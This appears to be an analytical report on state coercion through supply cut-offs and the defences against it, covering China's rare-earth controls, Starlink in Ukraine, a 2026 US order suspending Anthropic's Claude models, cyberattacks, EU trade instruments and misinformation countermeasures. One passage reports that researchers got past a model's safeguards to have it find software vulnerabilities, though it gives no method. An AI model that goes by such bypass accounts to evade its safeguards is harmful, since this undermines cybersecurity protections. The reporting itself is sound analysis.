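China's rare-earth controls of 2025 are the clearest case of successful leverage. In April China began requiring licenses to export some rare earths, and in October it announced a much wider rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, that rule covered any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value. President Trump then threatened a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

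The two governments reached a truce when Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October. China suspended the October rule for a year. In return, the United States postponed a rule that would have extended its export controls to subsidiaries of sanctioned Chinese firms, according to FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025). The United States also paused some tariffs for another year and dropped the planned 100 percent tariff, Fortune (2025) reported.

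This was coercion, even if China never issued a formal ultimatum, because it applied pressure and lifted it in exchange for concessions. But China gained less than the list suggests. Trump had threatened the 100 percent tariff after the October announcement, so dropping it only returned China to its earlier position. The American delay of the subsidiaries rule was a more substantial gain. It is also hard to say how much of the outcome was due to rare earths, because the United States was applying its own pressure throughout.

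China also kept the April licensing system. In October 2025 the White House said China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. After another summit in May 2026, the White House said only that China would address shortages of particular metals, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing*. The United States appears to have accepted the system.

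The suspension of the October rule was due to end on 10 November 2026, but China extended it by two months the day before (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). China later extended a separate pause on restrictions on mineral exports to the United States, including gallium and germanium, until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

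These short extensions let China renew its threat every few months, but the United States can reverse its own concession just as easily. If China brought back the October rule, the United States could bring back its subsidiaries rule, so each side has a reason to keep the bargain without having to trust the other. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had no such protection in the 1990s, because it could not immediately rebuild a destroyed weapons programme if sanctions were not lifted.

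### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, has connected Ukrainian troops at the front since 2022. In February 2023 SpaceX said it had taken steps to stop Ukrainian forces using the service to control drones. Chavez points out that these limits did not require an American government order, since the company set its own terms. Ukraine could not lift the limits by changing its policy, but it continued to use Starlink for communications.

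A later episode was closer to coercion between states. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off from Starlink if it did not agree to a deal on its minerals. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX operates Starlink, denied the report. Ukraine signed a minerals agreement at the end of April, but by then the United States had briefly suspended military aid, so the agreement is weak evidence that a threat over Starlink worked.

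Private control of these services makes threats to cut them off harder to judge. Just Security warns that one person can extend or withdraw them at will, and that governments may press companies into serving their foreign policy. A government threatening a cut-off needs the target to believe that the company will obey. If the company can also act on its own, the target may lose the service even after meeting all the government's demands.

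### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Chavez describes this as the first time the United States had used export controls to take a working AI model off the market.

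Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the controls to a discovery by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards and made it identify a number of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same ones, but it still trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of misuse and computing power for testing. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Mythos returned only to American organisations that the government had approved.

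Users abroad lost Fable for less than three weeks and could still use Anthropic's other models, so for many tasks the loss was probably small. The political effect was larger. The EU's cybersecurity agency was among those cut off, and the EU had to seek access from the White House instead of the company, according to *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026). Brussels said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (quoted in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, Bertuzzi, 2026).

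Many European politicians called the order a "kill switch". Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that it showed "tech sovereignty was never abstract". Reiners argues instead that the order was a hasty response to a security worry, using the only legal tool available. He adds that a government that wanted to coerce its allies has less self-destructive means than ordering its most profitable companies to shut off their services. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* also treats the order as a security measure, but objects that it sorted people by nationality rather than by threat, and so did not cover an American cybercriminal.

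Reiners is right that this was not coercion of Europe. Washington made no demand of foreign governments and offered them no way out. The concessions came from Anthropic, so the episode looks more like a government pressuring one of its own companies.

The order showed other governments that the United States could withdraw a model overnight, and the Commerce Department kept the power to do it again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). But this doesn't necessarily give Washington more leverage. The order applied to allies and rivals alike, whatever their policies, so a European government could conclude that it might lose access even if it did everything Washington wanted. That raises the perceived risk of a cut-off for governments that comply as well as for those that refuse. A cut-off aimed at one country, for a stated reason, would have raised the perceived risk more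 for those that refuse.

### How long the leverage lasts

A threat is easier to believe once a state has carried it out, but carrying it out also gives the target more reason to prepare for the next one. Suppose a country would lose 5 a month from a cut-off and would need 24 months to find a substitute, so its total loss, H, is 120. If p − q is 0.25, the country would concede up to 30 to avoid the cut-off. A short demonstration tied to a clear demand might raise p − q to 0.5, and the most the country would concede to 60. But if the country then prepares an alternative it could switch to in 6 months, H falls to 30 and the most it would concede falls to 15.

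There were signs of such preparation after the June order. Austria urged the EU to consider hosting Anthropic, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026). Reiners reports that the EU and Canada were jointly looking for alternatives to American AI after Washington declined to guarantee European access to US chips and models. European countries may not carry out these plans.

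Open-weight models offer a quicker way to escape dependence on American models. Reiners considers the Chinese models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi comparable in performance to American ones and much cheaper to run. Nobody can switch off a copy that a government has installed on its own computers, although the developer can stop publishing new versions. But running such a model for a whole country takes many chips and data centres, and Europe is short of large data centres and power stations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. A country that switches to open-weight models may still depend on American chips.

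Companies can also resist, though mostly by making the next cut-off more damaging for the government. Anthropic publicly disputed the June order but obeyed it the same day. Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift it, according to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Microsoft has promised to challenge orders to suspend its European services and keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners. Chavez concludes that measures like these can delay a cut-off and make it harder to hide, but cannot stop one, because a sanctions order overrides any contract.

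The opposing view is that dependence will grow faster than substitutes. Just Security argues that as AI spreads into power grids, hospitals, finance and defence, losing access will do far more damage than it would today. It also cites the concentration of resources in 2025, when the United States attracted 159 billion dollars of private AI investment and American institutions produced 40 notable models to Europe's three. According to Just Security, most other countries will probably spend at least the next decade hosting data centres for foreign firms that keep the chips and models. Farrell and Newman's theory supports this view, because users rarely leave an established hub unless many others leave with them.

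Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, has said that Europe is too far behind to "catch up on its own", according to Dawn's *Envoy warns EU to side with US in 'AI war' with China*. He has an interest in Europeans believing this, but the European Commission's own figures show that firms from outside the EU provide more than 80 percent of the EU's digital products and services.

Both views can be right, because diversification shortens the switching time T while the spread of AI raises the monthly loss L. In the example, the country that cut its switching time to 6 months would again concede up to 60 if its loss per month rose from 5 to 20. Which change is faster probably depends on the input. Models are the quickest to replace and rare-earth refineries are among the slowest, so China's leverage may outlast America's control of any one model. American leverage over chips and cloud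 services will probably last for a period between the two.

### Compared with cyber and military threats

Cutting off supplies usually demands less of a state than using force, because it takes a legal order and puts no soldiers at risk. A target can therefore believe that even a state with modest resolve would do it. In February 2026 the American Treasury proposed to bar the small Swiss bank MBaer from the American financial system. Chavez reports that the bank dropped its appeal against the loss of its licence the next day and went into liquidation, although the Treasury never finalised the measure. A government has far more ways to resist than a small bank, but the case shows how credible the threat of a cut-off can be when the state making it has cut off others before.

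Cutting off access also hurts the coercer, whose firms lose sales and may lose customers for good. In June, Americans lost access to Fable along with foreigners because Anthropic could not tell them apart. If AI companies could reliably verify nationality, the government could cut off one country without hurting its own citizens, which would make the threat more credible.

A cut-off is also visible. When a commerce ministry publishes an export rule, it is clear who is responsible, whereas after the attacks on American water systems in July 2026, it was unclear whether the Iranian government had ordered them and what it wanted the United States to do. Unlike most intruders, the ministry can also demonstrate its power without giving away a secret. The disadvantage is that the target knows whom to retaliate against. Trump, for example, retaliated with his tariff threat.

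The largest advantage of cutting off access is that it can be reversed. A supplier can restore a service within a day, and customers can see that it works. By contrast, withdrawing aircraft does not rebuild a bombed factory, and an intruder cannot prove that it has left a network. The target of a cut-off still has to worry about another one, but it can hold back part of its own concession, as the United States did with China.

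A cut-off cannot do much harm quickly unless the target depends heavily on a service that stops at once. Economic sanctions have succeeded in only about a third of cases, and less often between antagonists, partly because targets find other suppliers. A country that runs its hospitals and power grid on foreign models has much more to lose. But a supplier that cut off those models would have to accept responsibility for any deaths, and might find it harder to make that threat believable than a threat to withhold next year's chips.

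## Defences and the evidence for them

A target yields when C < (p − q) × H, so a government can resist coercion by reducing the harm it fears (H) or by making the coercer less likely to act (p). It can also keep C from falling by stopping foreign campaigns that would make a concession more acceptable at home. Agreements between rivals instead reduce the risk that a threat leads to a war neither side intended.

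### Limiting the damage from a cyberattack

Britain's NCSC has seen AI-assisted attacks rise sharply since September 2026, but it does not think they call for new kinds of defence (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers direct AI agents to search a network for weak points, using programs that security teams originally designed to test their own systems. The agents work faster and more thoroughly than people, but they exploit old weaknesses, and the NCSC concluded that established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

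Good practice mainly means patching known flaws, disconnecting systems that don't need to be on the internet, and keeping backups that an intruder cannot reach. It also includes segmentation, or dividing a network so that someone who breaks into the office computers cannot get to the machinery.

The NCSC based its judgement on the incidents that came to its attention, and it published no count of them. Current tools are "noisy", so the agency probably sees a large share of the attacks that use them and a smaller share of those by patient state hackers such as Volt Typhoon. The judgement is therefore good evidence about low-effort attacks with common tools and weaker evidence about pre-positioning by a major power.

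Prevention also has to work against repeated attempts. Suppose good practice cuts an attacker's chance of success from 50 percent per attempt to 5 percent. An attacker that tries 50 times, with independent results, still has a 92 percent chance of getting in at least once, and AI makes 50 attempts practical. But if defenders also catch the attacker and shut it out for good on 10 percent of attempts, its chance of ever getting in falls to about a third. Monitoring the network is therefore very valuable even when prevention is good, although the NCSC warns that future tools may be harder to detect.

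AI also helps defenders find flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update, and that the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in its core in one month. Each published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so an organisation that installs it late may be worse off than before. NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* tells organisations to get ready for a flood of fixes to decades of neglected software. After two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest test network, NCSC wanted patching done within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

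Fast patching can itself cause outages. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. A water company that installs every patch within hours has little time to test whether one will stop its pumps.

Defenders also cannot copy how attackers use AI, as NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* points out. When an attacking agent fails, the attacker loses a few dollars, but a defensive agent can cause harm itself, for example by wrongly disconnecting a hospital. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

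New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to assume that an intruder will get in, and to prepare to detect the intrusion and recover from it. Recovery reduces H directly, and real attacks provide evidence that it works. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Staff drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. The workers in Braham, Minnesota, did much the same with their water pump in 2026.

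Both attacks did little harm because people could still run the equipment without computers. That ability is expensive to keep because it requires trained staff and machines with manual controls. A company that automates to save money tends to lose it. Backups also undo only part of the harm. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days, helped by one copy of a vital database that survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the office there offline. It still lost around 300 million dollars.

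### Substitutes, reserves and promises of access

A country can reduce the harm from a supply cut-off by shortening the time it needs to find a replacement. Japan has been trying to do this the longest. In 2010, during a dispute over the Senkaku Islands, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months, though China denied imposing an embargo. Japan then paid for recycling, research and stockpiles, and helped to finance the Australian producer Lynas. Its dependence on China for rare earths fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over roughly the next decade.

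Japan's government deliberately reduced the country's dependence on Chinese rare earths, which is encouraging. But this took more than ten years, and Japan still bought nearly all its heavy rare earths, the scarcer kinds that high-temperature magnets need, from China. A new mine that takes a decade to open cannot help a state that is being threatened now.

The European Union has only recently started a similar effort. In July 2026 the European Commission, its executive, set up a task force to look for other sources of rare earths, according to Ma (2026), *EU's reported China trade risk task force reflects Brussels' strategic anxiety*. It is also planning a "solidarity instrument" that would help companies diversify and cushion the effect of retaliation. The plan needs money while member states are arguing over the EU's next long-term budget, according to Chen (2026), *EU is reportedly developing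 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China*. Both articles appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper hostile to the plans, but they draw on reporting by the Financial Times and Bloomberg.

A third proposal would put tariffs on products for which China supplies more than 40 percent of EU imports, possibly including semiconductors and rare earths, according to 观察者网's *欧盟对华憋新招* (2026), a Chinese report based on European coverage. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) supports such a measure. Europe's existing duties target unfair pricing, but a country can depend dangerously on a supplier that prices fairly. Zurstrassen and Schaupp warn that new instruments may not work until well into 2027. The tariffs would also raise prices for European buyers long before any cut-off, which might never happen.

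To protect its access to AI, a government can build its own models and data centres, often called sovereign AI, or install open-weight models that nobody can switch off. Neither defence has yet faced a real cut-off of a whole country. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was too short and narrow to count as a test.

Guaranteed access is another possible defence, and the International Energy Agency is a model for it. Oil-importing countries founded the agency in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. Members must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and they release oil together in an emergency, as they did after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The US Treasury estimated that the 2022 releases lowered American petrol prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon. The Treasury was judging its own government's policy, but even the low figure suggests that shared stocks reduce the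 harm.

Countries that depend on foreign AI could similarly share a reserve of computing power and the right to run a stored copy of a model for some months after a cut-off. In the earlier example, where a cut-off cost a country 5 a month for 24 months, a six-month reserve would reduce H from 120 to 90. If the country could switch in six months, the same reserve would reduce H from 30 to zero. Reserves therefore work better for AI models, which are quick to replace, than for chip-making machines.

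The IEA's members insured one another against oil producers outside the group, but an effective scheme for advanced AI would have to include the main supplier, the United States, whose decisions the other members fear. The US government has declined to guarantee European access. A copy of a model stored on a member's own soil would be a stronger guarantee than a treaty, but American companies would be reluctant to hand over their most valuable asset, and the US government might worry about theft.

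### Naming the attacker and threatening a response

Governments also try to deter coercion by identifying and punishing those responsible. The best evidence that this can work concerns theft rather than coercion. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in 2015 officials signalled that sanctions were coming. That September, President Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by 72 groups it believed were Chinese had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016.

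Much of the fall came before the agreement, however, and FireEye thought President Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military had contributed. Some groups may simply have become harder to see. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the deal. Public attribution and a believable threat of sanctions probably reduced one kind of hacking for two or three years.

A declared policy of responding to attacks does little if the target prefers not to name the attacker, as happened after the July 2026 attacks on American water systems. NATO has held since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual defence clause, but it has never invoked the clause in response to one. NATO's policy may have deterred the most serious attacks, or nobody may have wanted to launch them.

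Influence operations present a different problem because their sponsors usually hide. The Deterrence Playbook, published by EEAS in March 2026, therefore targets the businesses and intermediaries an operation depends on as well as the government behind it. EEAS proposes combining sanctions, police work, platform regulation and public education to make operations more expensive and harder to sustain. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, sets the modest aim of making Russia and others reconsider whether the effort is worth the money.

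No one has yet measured whether the Playbook has changed anything. The instruments it combines are older and have a mixed record. In July 2023 the EU sanctioned two Russian companies behind Doppelganger, a campaign that copied the websites of Western newspapers, and in September 2024 the United States seized 32 of the campaign's web domains. The operators registered new domains and continued the campaign. Sanctions and seizures may still have raised the cost of running these operations, but AI has been lowering it.

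In a related field, the protection of AI companies from foreign theft and sabotage, experts nevertheless put deterrence first. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, who ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important of the measures they considered, followed by sharing information about incidents. The ranking reflects their opinions rather than evidence of what works. Several of the paper's authors work for security companies that could profit from its recommendations, a conflict that they disclose and that independent reviewers took into account.

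### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, adopted in 2023, is the most explicit attempt by any group of states to deter economic coercion. It lets the EU restrict a coercer's trade and investment, among other measures. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* traces the idea to American tariffs and sanctions threats during President Trump's first term, and identifies the immediate cause as China's unofficial trade retaliation against Lithuania in 2021 in a dispute over Taiwan.

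The EU had never used the instrument by October 2026, according to 中华网's *欧盟新贸易武器剑指中国* (2026). The record gives little support for the idea that it went unused because it deterred coercion. China's rare-earth controls of 2025 hit European manufacturers after the instrument was in force, and the EU still did not invoke it.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument came closest to being tested in January 2026, when Trump threatened extra tariffs of 10 percent on eight European countries during the dispute over Greenland. SWP (2026), a Berlin research institute, thought the instrument could change American calculations at the right moment, though its procedures were fairly long. But the Associated Press (2026) reported that most of the EU's 27 members were sceptical about using it. Trump withdrew the threat. The European preparations may have helped, but the members' doubts were public, so a rival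 had reason to think retaliation unlikely.

These doubts stem from the voting rule. The Commission can examine a case, but a qualified majority of member states must agree that coercion is taking place before anyone considers countermeasures. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, from the European trade research group GTPO, collected 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. The countries directly targeted or most exposed never made up a qualified majority, which requires at least 15 states. The broadest episode involved seven, and 12 of the EU's 27 members do not appear in the data.

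The figures show that every vote would have depended on governments that were not under pressure and that might suffer if the coercer retaliated against the whole EU. A coercer can exploit this by targeting only a few countries. Countries outside a dispute may still vote to help those inside it, so the figures do not prove that a vote would fail.

GTPO proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, with published indicators that would oblige it to open an examination. Member states would still control any countermeasures. In signalling terms, the reform would tie the EU's hands in the early steps, which cost little, but leave it free to back out of countermeasures, which cost more. That would make a finding of coercion more likely but do less to convince a rival that punishment would follow. GTPO also proposes common funds for the countries that bear the most harm,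 which would lower H for the targets as well.

Zurstrassen and Schaupp likewise conclude that the EU has an instrument for responding to coercion but lacks the will to use it. Schaupp also wrote the GTPO paper, so the two sources are not independent.

The Commission is preparing tools that are easier to trigger. 观察者网 reports that a draft of the tariff proposal would let the Commission act unless a qualified majority objected, so opponents, rather than supporters, would have to find the votes. On 30 November 2026 the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, announced that a further instrument for limiting access to the European market would be unveiled on 9 December. B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026) compares it to an emergency brake because the Commission could restrict imports before completing an investigation.

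China has threatened to retaliate over these plans, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026). Preparing a defence against coercion can therefore provoke some of the pressure it is meant to prevent. Yet a firmer European stance may have helped in talks. Zurstrassen and Schaupp credit dialogue backed by credible leverage for China's agreement in October 2026 to limit its exports of hybrid cars and make its rare-earth licences more predictable.

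### Takedowns, warnings and labels

Platforms and AI companies mostly fight influence operations by removing accounts. Takedowns seem to work best against small campaigns such as the one against Sanae Takaichi, though nobody knows how many people that campaign would have reached otherwise. Removing accounts also does little against operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

Another approach is prebunking, or psychological inoculation, which teaches people about manipulation before they meet it. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek and colleagues made short videos explaining techniques such as scapegoating and false choices. In six controlled experiments with 6,464 people, viewers became better at spotting the techniques. The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and tested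 22,632 users with a single question. Within a day of seeing a video, viewers were about 5 percent better at recognising the technique.

This is strong evidence of a small effect, since it comes from a real platform and a large sample. But recognising scapegoating in a quiz is different from resisting a chatbot that makes dozens of mostly accurate claims about the price of an alliance, because such claims use none of the tricks the videos teach people to spot. The effect was also measured only hours later, whereas a coercer can wait for months.

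Warnings can also make people distrust genuine information. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, warned participants about fabricated videos before showing them political clips. The warning did not help them identify fakes, and it made them more likely to think genuine videos were fake. Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found a similar side effect in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, where fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones.

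Suppose people believe 80 of 100 true stories and 40 of 100 false ones, and a warning lowers those numbers to 70 and 30. They now believe fewer false stories, but they are no better at telling false stories from true ones, since the gap is still 40. A government in a crisis would find it somewhat easier to dismiss a rival's forgery but somewhat harder to convince its own citizens of a real threat.

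Labelling text as AI-written appears to do little to reduce its persuasive effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label naming AI or a human expert as the author believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

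With content provenance, a camera or AI program attaches a signed record of how an image, sound recording or video was made, and anyone can then check whether the file has been altered. Large technology companies back the leading standard, C2PA. However, the record may not reach viewers. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube told users anything about its origin. A malicious state can also use software that attaches no record, so the absence of one doesn't show whether a file is genuine.

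If phones signed their recordings by default, a minister could more easily show that a fabricated video did not come from a real camera, which would weaken blackmail with fakes. But signing would strengthen blackmail with real recordings, because a minister filmed taking a bribe could no longer claim that AI had made the video.

### Disclosing the material first

An official can make a blackmailer's threat worthless by revealing the material. Singapore's politicians did this in 2024 when they were threatened with fabricated photographs, which was relatively easy because the pictures were false. An official who reveals a true secret suffers the full harm of exposure, so disclosure helps only if meeting the demand would be worse.

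Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign in France prepared for a leak. It told the press that hackers were targeting it, and its staff fed false documents to people trying to steal their passwords. Two days before the final vote, someone published a large collection of real and fake campaign emails. The French electoral commission asked the media not to report the contents, and most complied. Macron won with 66 percent. Jeangène Vilmer (2019), in *The “Macron Leaks” Operation*, attributes the leak's failure partly to the preparations, but also to luck and mistakes by the hackers. Macron was also far ahead in the polls, so he would probably have won anyway. The false documents had a disadvantage, since a campaign that admits to planting forgeries makes all its papers look suspect.

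Governments can also disclose a rival's plans. On 3 February 2022 American officials announced that Russia was preparing a staged video of a Ukrainian attack as an excuse for war. The disclosure did not deter Russia from invading three weeks later, but it may have made other countries quicker to reject Russia's justifications. It also revealed intelligence that the United States might have wanted to keep secret.

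### Rules for crises

Governments have also made promises meant to keep a confrontation from getting out of control, but none of the main ones includes a way to check compliance.

| Commitment | Who has made it | Who has not | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | The United States, Britain and France in 2022, and China in a joint statement with the United States in 2024 | Russia | People, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons |
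| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | About sixty countries | China and Russia | Testing, training, senior oversight, and the ability to switch systems off |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November 2026) | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

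The nuclear pledges bear most directly on coercion because a state that has promised to keep humans in control finds it harder to claim that a machine will carry out its threat. But governments that trust their arsenals give up little by making these pledges, and the weaker states that might want automatic launch have less reason to join them. Even a sincere pledge covers only the final decision, not the software's advice to the people making it.

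The first version of the 2023 declaration, which the United States published in February, asked states to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The version opened for endorsement in November dropped this request. The declaration is not legally binding, and researchers have not shown that any endorsing country has cancelled or changed a weapon because of it. Its most likely effect is to spread common standards among allies, who were already unlikely to threaten one another.

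The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the Paris Call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. Its shared alerts could help a government learn that a rival's strange behaviour was caused by a software failure, but neither of the two leading AI powers has promised to send any.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains why stricter agreements are difficult. Nuclear arms control relied on physical measurement. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors used a device that told them apart by the pattern of neutrons their warheads emitted. No comparable test shows what an AI system will do. Private companies also build most AI, and it can change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating. Nuclear arms control has also weakened, since New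 START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than limits on weapons. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed one such measure, an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems. Their model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other, banned mock attacks and arranged regular meetings between naval officers. Dangerous encounters became less frequent afterwards, though US-Soviet relations were also improving.

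A new agreement could require drones to identify themselves, keep a set distance and turn back on a signal, and require governments to report malfunctions quickly. In the earlier example, stray flights left the target only 70 percent sure that a drone crossing its border showed resolve. If the agreement halved the rate of straying, the target would be 78 percent sure, so it would be less likely to mistake an accident for a threat and more likely to take a deliberate incursion seriously.

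Reports of malfunctions would be harder to rely on. A state could call a deliberate drone flight an accident, or might not want to admit that it had lost control of a drone. The naval agreement had an advantage because captains could see each other's ships and compare accounts, whereas the evidence about a drone's orders is in software that its owner will not show.
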